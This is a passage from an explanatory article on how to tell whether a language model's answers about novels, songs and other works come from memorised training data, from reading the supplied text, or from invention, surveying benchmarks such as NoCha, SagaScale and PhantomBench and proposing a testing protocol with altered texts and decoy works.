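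The result for *The Divine Comedy* has a simpler explanation. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries and found that Gemini's full-text versions were sometimes incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. Gemini tended to summarize chapter by chapter, and Dante's poem has 100 cantos. A summary that stops partway through will lose to a complete one even if the model read every line correctly. The 25 pairs also involve only ten summaries, so five unfinished full-text summaries would be enough for the ones written from memory to win every comparison.

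### More complete does not mean more accurate

The judge had to say which summary was more complete and contained events or characters missing from the other. It wasn't asked which was true, and its prompt did not include the book. If a summary of *Ulysses* written from memory described a visit that never takes place, the visit would count as extra information. Invented events could also earn credit for a full-text summary, so it's unclear which kind of summary benefited. The researchers read samples from the four unusual works themselves and mostly agreed with the judges, but they don't report how many statements in either kind of summary were false.

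The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, also always puts the memory summary first. A judge that favors the first text it reads would raise every book's score. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) cites research that identified 12 kinds of bias in models used as judges. Using two judges, as Fu and colleagues did, helps expose a model's preference for its own writing, but not a preference that both judges share.

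It is also impossible to verify that the models followed the instruction to ignore prior knowledge. A summary of *Hamlet* could say that Ophelia drowns in the same words whether the model read this in Gertrude's speech or remembered it. Leaving out the title does little to prevent recall when the text opens with a famous line or names its hero on every page. The experiment therefore compares memory alone with memory plus the text. It shows that adding the text usually helps, but not how much of a full-text summary comes from reading.

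A model's visible reasoning sometimes shows that it is using memory. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for handling very long inputs, tested models on a public set of questions and found signs in their reasoning that they had memorised some of it. After the researchers excluded those tasks, their system's lead over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shrank. They could not check models whose reasoning they didn't have. A model may also use a memory without mentioning it, so reasoning that shows no sign of memory doesn't prove that the answer came from the text.

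### Novels that a model cannot remember

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing books too new to be in the training data. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) did this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* with a test called NoCha. They asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The test has 1,001 pairs about 63 books published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics.

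In NoCha, a model receives a whole book and one claim at a time. Claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model earns credit only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. One pair on NoCha's website is about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. The novel eventually reveals that the "key" is a cure for a poison.

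GPT-4o did best, labelling 55.8% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. None of the open-weight models beat chance. Karpinska and colleagues compare these figures with 97.4% for human readers, but the human figure is based on 152 single claims about six books. GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single claims correctly, so the fairer gap is roughly 20 percentage points instead of 40.

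Those models are now more than two years old, and *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer ones have "largely conquered" the public subset of NoCha. But that subset covers only out-of-copyright classics, because the researchers kept the claims about recent novels private. Success on it could therefore reflect better reading, better recall or both. Even the private part will become less useful as the novels of 2023 and 2024, and discussions of them, enter the training data of later models.

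Another approach is to ask the same questions with and without the book. *NovelQA* (2024) does this with older, widely available novels. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), it has 2,305 questions about 89 novels, on topics such as plot, setting and relationships between characters. Without the books, GPT-4 answered 60.94% of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form and 34.30% when it had to write its own answers. Claude 2.1 scored 51.77% and 22.36%. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers must have been lucky guesses. Written answers are harder to guess, so GPT-4's score on them suggests that it could answer about a third of the questions from memory. A score with the book in the prompt would therefore overstate how well the model reads unless the score without the book were subtracted or at least reported.

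Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, removed questions that models could answer from memory. They had a model write questions about 77 English and 26 Chinese novels, using Wikipedia or Baidu Baike synopses and passages from the books, and checked the answers online. They then put every question to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without the book, and discarded any that at least one model got right. This step removed most of the 11,584 original questions, and the final set had 1,124. At least one of the four models could answer most questions about the plots of these novels without being given the text, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

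The best score without the book on the remaining questions was 11.7%. The table shows the scores of four models with million-token context windows when they received text from the novel.

| Model | Three excerpts | Repeated searches of the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
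| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

The rise from at most 11.7% to 79.6% is strong evidence that a model can learn things from a novel in its prompt that it could not recall. Three of the models did much better with the whole book than with excerpts. GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from the whole book, even though the text fitted in its context window. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. Du and colleagues also found mistakes in five of the 100 questions they checked by hand, so even a model that read the book perfectly might not score 100%.

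The score without the book is low because Du and colleagues kept only questions that four models had failed. *SagaScale* is good evidence about how models read when they can't recall the answer, but it can't show what a model does when it remembers an answer and the text gives a different one.

### When the text and the memory disagree

Suppose a user pastes in the 1908 lyrics of "Take Me Out to the Ball Game" with Katie changed to Susie, and asks for the heroine's name. The pasted lyrics and the model's memory of the original both affect the same probabilities for the next token, with no separate step for choosing between them. Some attention heads copy words from earlier in the prompt, while others retrieve remembered facts, as in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments.

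In a simplified picture, the two contributions add up:

score of a name = support from the prompt + support from the weights

The software converts scores into probabilities, and at a temperature of 1, a one-point lead makes a name about 2.7 times as likely. If Susie gets five points from the prompt and Katie gets four from the weights, the model answers "Susie" about 73% of the time and "Katie" about 27%. If the song were more famous and Katie got seven points from the weights, the model would answer "Katie" about 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real model has many interacting components whose effects don't simply add up. Still, the example shows why different models could give different answers to the same altered text, and why repeating the new name or rewording the question could change the result.

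Researchers create such conflicts by entity substitution, replacing a name in a passage with another of the same kind. Longpre and colleagues used it in 2021 to study how question-answering models handled passages that contradicted what they had learned. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a recent version to produce training data. A model receives a passage and a new answer, and rewrites as little as possible so that the passage supports that answer. A model that gave the original answer from memory would then be wrong, so training on many such passages should encourage it to read the passage.

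There is no general rule about which source a model follows. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to follow the supplied text over their own knowledge, but note that knowledge in the weights can override the text. Fouilhé and colleagues' results varied with the model and the wording, which supports a more cautious conclusion. But their results concern simple facts such as capitals, which can be stated in a short, standalone sentence, whereas a novel may mention a character thousands of times.

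*∞Bench* (2024) replaced the names of main characters and other prominent entities in whole novels to produce "fake novels", then asked models to summarise them and answer questions about them. But when Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these novels, it recognised the originals and identified which names had changed. They mention this in a footnote without saying how many excerpts they tried. A model that recognises *Pride and Prejudice* under new names could recall that Elizabeth marries Darcy and swap in the new names, so the right answer would still come from memory.

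A changed event is harder to disguise than a changed name, because the rest of the story still depends on the original. If somebody rewrote the last scene of *Hamlet* so that the prince survives, the earlier warnings and threats would still foreshadow his death. A model's answer that he dies might come from memory of the play, or from a reasonable inference from the unaltered acts that misses the new ending. We therefore can't predict from the evidence on facts and names how often a model would overlook a changed ending. Small changes may be the hardest to detect, since Zhang and colleagues found that errors increased as the distinguishing words made up less of the prompt.

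*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from fiction. The researchers asked models to play characters from novels at a particular point in the story, and gave them notes on how each character's values and relationships had developed by then. In one experiment, they replaced these with notes on a different character from the same novel. Qwen3-32B then did no better than with no notes. A model the researchers had trained on this kind of task scored 4.7 points lower than it did without notes, on a scale of 1 to 100. The wrong notes apparently led this second model away from a portrayal it could otherwise have produced. Its training may have made it unusually dependent on the notes, and the experiment used only about 120 test questions per model.

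Yu and colleagues propose that models may be starting to rely more on memory. In their tests, several of the strongest models did worse when they received excerpts from a novel, and the researchers suggest these models may learn to ignore the prompt because using their own knowledge is more efficient. But the detailed results suggest a different problem, at least when the text is incomplete.

### One chapter or one verse

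A model that has only part of a work may fill in the rest from memory, as with the single verse of the baseball song. If a user asks it to describe Mr Bingley from the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, it might add that he falls in love with Jane, which happens in the novel but not in the supplied text. With an obscure novel, the model could invent a romance in the same way.

The best available measurements concern a different error, in which the model rejects a true claim because the excerpts don't mention it. Karpinska and colleagues used a keyword search to select the excerpts most relevant to each claim, and gave GPT-4o those excerpts instead of the whole book. The excerpts averaged 285 words, and 50 of them covered about 17% of a typical novel.

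| Text supplied to GPT-4o | True claims labelled correctly | False claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% |

The last row covers only the 617 pairs about books that fitted in GPT-4o's context window, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern is clear. With five excerpts, the model called about two thirds of the true claims false. Its high score on false claims comes mostly from this tendency to answer "false", because a model that always did so would get all of them right. The prompt also didn't let the model answer that the excerpts left a claim unsettled. GPT-4o could hardly have filled the gaps from memory, because nearly all the novels were too recent.

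*PRELUDE* shows a similar tendency with books that models do remember. Yu and colleagues had two models invent 795 short backstories for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books judged whether each was consistent with the novel. In one, the priest Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* goes to India and studies a medical text that makes him an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel.

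The models judged the backstories once without the book and once with 40 excerpts of 500 tokens each. The scores below are F1 scores averaged across the labels. F1 combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it applies that label wrongly. Tossing a coin would score about 50.

| Model | No text | 40 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
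| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 60.7 |

The excerpts helped the models that did worst from memory and hurt the three that did best. Those three models' scores should have stayed about the same if they had ignored the excerpts, so the excerpts clearly influenced their answers. Yu and colleagues found that models with excerpts called more backstories contradictory, often because of minor or debatable details. Perhaps a model working from memory considers the whole story, while a model with excerpts gives too much weight to the scenes it has. Yu and colleagues did not test the models with the complete books, so their results don't show that reading a whole novel is worse than remembering it.

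Many of the correct answers also came with faulty reasons. On a sample of 100 backstories, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68.7% correct without the book, but in its best run it gave both the right answer and valid reasons for only 43%. People who knew the books got 82% right, with valid reasons for 79%.

Some systems let a model search for more text when the first excerpts are not enough, but this works only if the model detects that something is missing. Du and colleagues found that models that often gave wrong answers from a few excerpts, instead of declining to answer, tended to do worse when they could search repeatedly. The researchers think overconfident models stop searching too soon. Explicitly telling a model to stay within the text may also help, as it did in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, though the questions there were not about fiction.

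The reverse problem arises when a user wants the model to use only the first part of a story. A model playing Harry Potter in his first year should not behave as though he had lived through the fifth book. Song and colleagues gave models only material from before the relevant chapter. On scenes from five well-known books, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.3 out of 100 for matching the character's actions when given only the character's identity and the chapter number, and 68.1 when given six excerpts from the text so far. For new situations outside the story's world, the excerpts raised its score by only 2.3 points, to 55.7. These scores measure whether behaviour suits that stage of the story, not how often later chapters influenced a reply. If a model has memorised the series, leaving later chapters out of the prompt doesn't remove them from its memory.

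### How reading goes wrong

A model can be wrong about a book even when it has the complete text and no memory of the book. Karpinska and colleagues read seven novels and examined the explanations that models gave for their answers about them. Among answers with the right label, the explanation was wrong in 13 of 77 cases for Claude 3 Opus, 15 of 69 for GPT-4o and 27 of 41 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives examples from both right and wrong answers.

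| Reading error | Example |
|---|---|
| Treating an irrelevant passage as evidence | A narrator lists things that mystery prologues usually contain, such as a bloody handprint. GPT-4o takes them for clues to how the first victim dies |
| Moving an event | Claude 3 Opus places a rescue from late in *Assassin Eighteen* before a conversation that happens much earlier |
| Rejecting what the text implies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet won't accept that a helpful ghost in *Inheritance* is benevolent, because the novel doesn't say so explicitly |
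| Inventing a quotation | GPT-4o quotes a sentence from *Safe and Sound* in which Tyson chokes the narrator. No such sentence or event is in the book |

The model confabulated the invented quotation even though it had the whole novel in its prompt. A real line of dialogue accompanied the quotation and made it more convincing. Supplying the text doesn't guarantee that a quotation is real, but it lets the user search the text for it.

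Reading is harder when the evidence is scattered. On a sample of NoCha pairs, the commercial models got 59.8% right when one or two sentences were enough to answer, 47.6% when they needed a longer passage and 41.6% when they needed the whole book. Simpler tests don't measure this difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo got only 40.2% of NoCha pairs right, though it had scored 100% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text.

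Extra text can also distract a model. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same claims about stories from four collections, giving them either only the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens on average) or the entire collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the full collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy changed little. The position of a passage can matter too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models have more trouble using information from the middle of a long text.

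These problems seem to have shrunk but not disappeared. In *SagaScale*, accuracy with the whole book in the prompt was 6.3 points lower across all novels of up to a million tokens than across those of up to 128,000, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well at every length. When the prompt contained a long novel, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also often failed to put their answer in the requested format, even though following that instruction requires no understanding of the plot.

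Errors of recall, unlike reading errors, depend on how often a work or detail appeared in the training data. They often replace the true version with a better-known one, as when Opus 4.8 put George in the polygraph chair. A reading error can affect a novel that nobody has discussed online, and it may disappear when the user supplies only the relevant chapter. Shortening the text shouldn't correct a false memory in the same way, although it may help by making the true version more prominent.

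Even with new books, models may draw on general knowledge as well as the text. The commercial models labelled 56.4% of NoCha pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on what they know about the real world when a story is set there. This knowledge would help with a detective story set in Victorian London but mislead in a world with its own rules. They caution that the claims about fantasy novels may have been harder, and those books were also longer on average.

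With a classic, both kinds of error can appear in one answer. Suppose a model summarises *Frankenstein* with the full text in its prompt. If it writes that lightning brings the creature to life, it has probably recalled the films, because the novel has no such scene. If it puts the creature's story after Elizabeth's murder instead of before it, it has more likely lost track of the order of events in the text. If it leaves out the frame story of Captain Walton's voyage, which many retellings also omit, either explanation would fit.

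## How can a tester tell recall, reading and invention apart?

A tester can ask a model the same question about a work under three conditions, giving it only the title, the full text, or a copy altered to change the answer. If the model gives the original answer when shown the altered copy, it is relying on recall. If it gives the new answer, it is reading. If its answer matches neither version, it has invented something or misread the text. Asking similar questions about works that don't exist shows how often the model invents details and how often it could be right by luck. Simpler methods produce results that have more than one possible explanation.

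### Titles, passages and hidden names

The simplest test is a title-only question, such as "What is the heroine of 'Take Me Out to the Ball Game' called?" With web search off, the model has no text to read the name from, so a right answer comes from recall or luck. Asking which sport the song is about would not test recall, because the model can infer the answer from the title. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since a model may have learned a fact but fail to produce it when the question is worded a certain way, as Opus 4.8 did with the polygraph scene.

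Asking a model to continue a passage tests its memory of the wording. *Memorization* (2025) gave models 500 tokens from a book and had them write the next 30. The nine books ranged from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to obscure works with no reader ratings online. In one version, the model received only the book's first 500 tokens and then continued from its own output, so an early error could affect everything after it. In another, every 500-token prompt came from the book itself, which tests whether the model can continue the text from any point.

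A 500-token prompt is longer than the whole baseball song, so testing lyrics requires a much shorter prompt. Asking the model to continue a passage can also give misleading results if the model refuses on copyright grounds or the passage contains a famous quotation.

Chang and colleagues' hidden-name test for novels needs no long quotation, so it is less likely to trigger a copyright refusal. Each passage had 40 to 60 tokens and contained no names except the hidden one. To see how well ordinary guessing would do, the researchers also gave the passages to BERT, an older language model. BERT scored close to zero on every book in their published top 20 except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13% right. They then found that novel in BERT's training data, so the exception supports the test.

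The rule against other names matters. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023) applied a similar test to books on archaeology, using sentences that could contain several names. With one sentence from *Hawaiki, Ancestral Polynesia*, the result depended on which name was missing. When the last name in a sequence was missing, ChatGPT answered "Darwin" three times before arriving at "Simpson". The study concludes that some of ChatGPT's correct answers may have come from clues in the sentence rather than memory of the book.

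The test also can't show how often a model invents, because Chang and colleagues told the model that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess even if it was uncertain. This helps bring out weak memories, but it also makes the model invent a name whenever it doesn't remember one.

### Decoys and altered texts

Decoy works, which are made up, let a tester recognise an invention without knowing the true answer. It is hard to make titles that sound real but aren't. *PhantomBench* built many of its names by joining a common pattern from real names to a rarer phrase from others. It then searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any that appeared. The collection ends in 2023, so a newer work could still share a name with a decoy. For a short list of titles, *PhantomBench* suggests searching the web instead.

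Another approach is to invent the creator. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) used ChatGPT to replace the subject of existing questions with a plausible but non-existent one, such as a Japanese name for the creator of an anime series, and then checked the results by hand.

Decoys also seem to be a fair substitute for little-known works. Across eight models, *PhantomBench* found that how often models abstained on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with how often they abstained on rare real names, but only 0.32 with how often they abstained on common ones.

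A decoy can be too easy to spot. Human raters found the invented names of events, places and works as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific. The three models that abstained most on invented names in *PhantomBench* also tended to abstain more on common real names, so a test with decoys also needs famous works. A decoy becomes less useful once people have written about it. News reports have discussed Isabel Allende's non-existent *Tidewater Dreams* since May 2025, so a model trained later could correctly recall that it was a fake.

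A tester can alter a text to check whether a model follows the prompt when it contradicts what the model remembers. Keeping the rest of the text consistent with each change takes care. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) altered factual texts, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, and wrote rules to ensure that parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. This took about two hours per document, and people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted.

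All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7%. Yet when models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Familiar names apparently help a model work through a text even when it doesn't repeat a remembered answer. A wrong answer about an altered song is therefore weak evidence of recall unless it matches the original song.

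Tighidet and colleagues also criticise an earlier comparison for using different questions for its real and invented texts, because one set may have been harder. They used matched questions and sorted them by whether the answer changes, stays the same or is missing from the text. This method works equally well for fiction.

Leaving out part of a text can also expose recall. *MeReader* (2026) describes an e-book assistant that should discuss only what its user has read so far. Its developers tested ten models with 30 spoiler questions each on *1984*, *Of Mice and Men* and *The Death of Ivan Ilych*, and listed facts that a model must not reveal before the reader reached a certain point. If a model reveals such a fact without having the relevant pages, it has either recalled it or guessed well. If it reveals nothing, it may still be able to recall the ending but be following the instruction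 to answer only from the excerpts.

### Asking whether the model knows

A test that asks about a song's second verse only if the model first says it knows the song would underestimate how often the model invents details for people who ask about the verse directly. In *PhantomBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted only 3% of invented medical, scientific and legal terms when asked whether they existed, but it explained what 35% of them meant. Asking whether the model knows the song first may therefore be a good way for users to avoid inventions. In a test, the two questions belong in separate conversations, because a model that has just said it knows a song may be more likely to describe it.

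A later method has the model check what it wrote. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025). They had each model rewrite true sentences with one detail changed, such as moving the musician Paul Mounsey from Scotland to Ireland. They then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation, either directly or with an instruction to think step by step.

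| Model | False sentences caught, asked directly | False sentences caught, step by step | Share of step-by-step warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 89.2% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the step-by-step version caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also caught more when the subject was popular on Wikipedia. It would probably be least useful for obscure songs, where users need it most.

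These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurately current models would do this. The falsehoods were also created for the test, so they may differ from the errors models actually make. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed word and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to fill it in, it chose the planted falsehood 3.17% of the time, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the falsehoods resemble real errors, but the evidence is modest.

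### Asking who wrote it, several times

A tester can also look for disagreement between answers instead of asking the model to judge them. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced such a consistency check in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. They compare it to asking witnesses an open question separately, since people who were not there are unlikely to invent the same details.

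Researchers asked six models for five titles of books or articles on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it as invented if there were no results. Four experts each labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 76.7%.

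For each title, the researchers then asked the model in three separate sessions who the authors were. The same model compared the lists of names in pairs and rated how much they overlapped:

consistency score = average overlap between the author lists

Three answers make three pairs, and the score is the average overlap across those pairs. If two answers name the same author and the third names somebody else, the overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, so the score is 33%. A high score suggests that the model learned about the work in training, and a low one suggests that the work is invented.

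With GPT-4, the consistency check scored a random real title higher than a random invented one about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed and counting the yeses worked about as well, at 89%. The consistency check did better than the yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both methods worked best for these two models and GPT-4. Neither method was effective with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

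The check fails when a title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked who wrote it, it answered Hillier and Lieberman all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, it named John Tukey, who wrote the real *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that many invented titles were mixtures of real ones, so this is a likely way for the check to fail.

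This could be a serious problem with creative works. If a tester invented a title in the style of a Sherlock Holmes story, a model would probably name Arthur Conan Doyle every time. It would be better to ask who the client is or how Holmes solves the case, because the title doesn't suggest an obvious answer. Agrawal and colleagues similarly propose, for other subjects, asking repeatedly for notable details and comparing them.

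The opposite error is also likely with songs. If a model knows a song well but not who wrote it, its answers will vary and the check will label a real song as invented. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is true. A model that puts the wrong character in a scene every time will pass the check.

Other methods use the same principle. Kadotani and colleagues describe one from 2023 that generates a text ten or more times and measures how much the versions differ. These methods need no outside source, but they multiply the computation needed for every answer. For a song or film, searching for the title and the creator's name is usually quicker and more reliable.

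### A protocol with twelve combinations

A fuller test combines four kinds of work with three kinds of prompt. The works should all be songs or all short stories, so that their lengths are similar.

- **Known works** are famous and out of copyright, such as "Take Me Out to the Ball Game".
- **Obscure works** are real and have an available text, but few people have quoted or discussed them. *MEMENTO* (2026) treats the more than 30% of books in *NovelQA* whose texts are not public as unlikely to have been memorised. This is a reasonable starting point, but copyright alone is no guarantee, since Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B.
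- **Post-cutoff works** came out well after the model's training data ends. Magazine stories are a convenient source. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, a study of role-playing models, used 20 English short stories published that year.
- **Invented works** have a title and text that the tester wrote and has never published.

For each work, the tester prepares three prompts, one with only the title, one with the full text and one with an altered text, and asks the same three questions with each. For the baseball song, the tester could ask for the heroine's first name, where her young man offers to take her, and who wins the game. Changing Katie to Susie throughout the lyrics changes the first answer, but the second is still a show. The winner isn't given in the song, so "the home team" is an invention with every prompt.

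With ten works of each kind and five samples per question, the test produces 1,800 answers:

4 kinds of work × 10 works × 3 prompts × 3 questions × 5 samples = 1,800

Every sample needs a new conversation, with web search and other tools off and the same system prompt, or none. An API is better than a chat app, which may add instructions or search results. The prompt should also allow the model to decline to answer, using the same wording each time. For example, Du and colleagues used prompts with excerpts from novels that let a model answer "NONE". When the prompt contains lyrics, the question must ask about "the lyrics below". Otherwise the model could fairly answer "Katie", the name in the famous song, even if the supplied copy has "Susie".

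The table shows what to expect when the tester asks for the heroine's name.

| Source of the answer | Title only | Full lyrics | Lyrics with Susie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Katie | Katie | Katie |
| Reading | Not possible | Katie | Susie |
| Invention | Another name, often a different one each time | Another name | Another name |

The full lyrics show whether the model can find the answer at all, but they can't separate recall from reading, because both lead to "Katie". If the model can't find the answer in the full lyrics, a wrong answer about the altered lyrics isn't evidence about its memory. Before blaming the model, the tester should also check that the text arrived, for instance by asking for the last line.

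A reliable model would answer "Katie", "Katie" and "Susie" for the known song. For a work it doesn't know, it would decline to answer from the title alone but read the answer from either text. If it often names the right heroine of an invented song from the title alone, the question is too easy to guess. To estimate recall, the tester should subtract the share of these lucky guesses from the share of correct title-only answers about known works.

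The altered texts allow another calculation:

reliance on memory = original answers ÷ (original answers + changed answers)

Suppose a model gives 50 answers about the heroines of altered known songs. If 12 match the original, 36 match the altered text and two match neither, its reliance on memory is 12 out of the 48 answers that match either version, or 25%. For invented works, the figure should be close to zero because the model has never seen the original. If the model also does badly on altered versions of invented works, the changes may have made the texts confusing. Five answers about one song are less informative than one answer about each of five songs, so the number of works matters more than the number of samples.

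### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct | Invented | Abstained | Inventions among answers that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Model A gives more correct answers than Model B (60 versus 50), but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually invents one, while Model B usually abstains. As a result, one in three of Model A's answers is wrong (30 of 90), compared with one in six of Model B's (10 of 60).

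The percentages in the last column follow a formula from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

They also calculate an index that deducts a point for each wrong answer:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Model A scores 30 and model B scores 40, but the ranking depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses k points, A scores 60 − 30k and B scores 50 − 10k, so A scores higher only when k is below 0.5. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz might accept a penalty that low and choose A, while someone fact-checking a film review should choose B.

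Real models show similar differences. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama invented 30% of all its answers and Gemma 58.7%. Llama abstained far more often. The rates rise to 49% and 96% if they are calculated only over answers that were not correct, so a tester has to state which denominator a hallucination rate uses.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on the index with a score of 20. The difference implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong. In the September standings, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 67%, with an index of 43. By the same subtraction, it got about 24% of the questions wrong, which is roughly three quarters of those it didn't get right. The questions are deliberately hard and the models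 have no search tool, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions about films.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading too. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the September standings, at 1%. It almost never answers wrongly, but that doesn't mean it knows much. A model that abstained on every question would have an index of zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original 2025 comparison.

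It also matters which questions a model declines. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists a measure called abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. If 32 of model B's 40 abstentions were about decoys and eight were about songs whose lyrics it had in the prompt, its abstention precision would be 80%. Scoring decoys separately from real works makes the inappropriate abstentions easy to see.

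A tester needs to count copyright refusals separately from abstentions. If 20 of model B's 40 abstentions were refusals to quote lyrics, excluding them would raise its rate of invented answers from 20% (10 of 50) to 33% (10 of 30). The tester also needs to split long replies into separate claims.

### What counts as the right answer

A tester needs to know which version of a work a model's answers refer to. When Cooper and colleagues compared the *Harry Potter* text they had recovered from a model with a copy of the book, they found a line in which Hagrid says he will take Sirius's motorbike back to him. The line appears in editions printed before 2004, but their copy had a different one, so the model seemed to have invented it.

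A tester can fix many such problems by rewording the question. Jackson and colleagues revised or removed questions with more than one possible answer. For example, they added the court and year to a question about which case dealt with a point of contract law. A question about a song or novel can likewise name the version, and one about a film can specify the cinema release or the director's cut.

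For books and songs, the full text is the best evidence. For films and television, it is the released version, because actors and editors depart from scripts. A script is still very useful for checking who says a line, but some of its scenes may not appear in the released version. Fan wikis can help a tester find the right episode, but they are less reliable for settling a dispute. Their writers may work from memory and repeat the same common mistake as the model. The model may also have learned the mistake from the wiki, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

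Testers also need to check model-written reference answers against the work. *MeReader* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reference answers for its comprehension questions. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that reads the novel correctly will lose a point.

A tester should not score interpretations as facts. It is a fact that Katie Casey turns down a show, and an interpretation that the song is about women's independence. A model that offers this interpretation hasn't invented anything, even if the tester disagrees with it. But if the model supports it with a scene in which Katie joins the team, the tester should count that scene as an invention. Some questions fall in between, such as whether a character would plausibly have acted in a certain way. Even people who knew the novels in *PRELUDE* sometimes got such judgements wrong. It is better to leave these questions out of a test of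 invention, or to have several readers answer them first and keep only those they agree on.

### When a model explains how it knows

A model may output a claim that it remembers a scene from the novel, or that it has only read reviews. This claim is weak evidence of the answer's source, because the model generates both by next-token prediction. Training changes the weights but doesn't record which documents each fact came from, so the model can produce a plausible account of its sources without being able to look them up.

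Such statements have some value. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers about whether a title existed worked about as well as the consistency check, so they reflected something about what it had learned. But correct answers about whether a book exists don't show that a model can identify whether a fact about it came from the text, a study guide or the film. Outsiders usually can't check a model's claims about its sources, because they can't see the training data.

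A claim about the prompt is easier to check. To test a model's claim that its answer comes from the pasted lyrics, the tester can ask for the exact line and search the prompt for it. The model could have recalled a line of an unaltered song from training, but a correct quotation of the line about Susie in the altered song almost certainly came from the prompt, because only the tester's copy contains it.

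## Why is it hard to say whether a newer model version is better?

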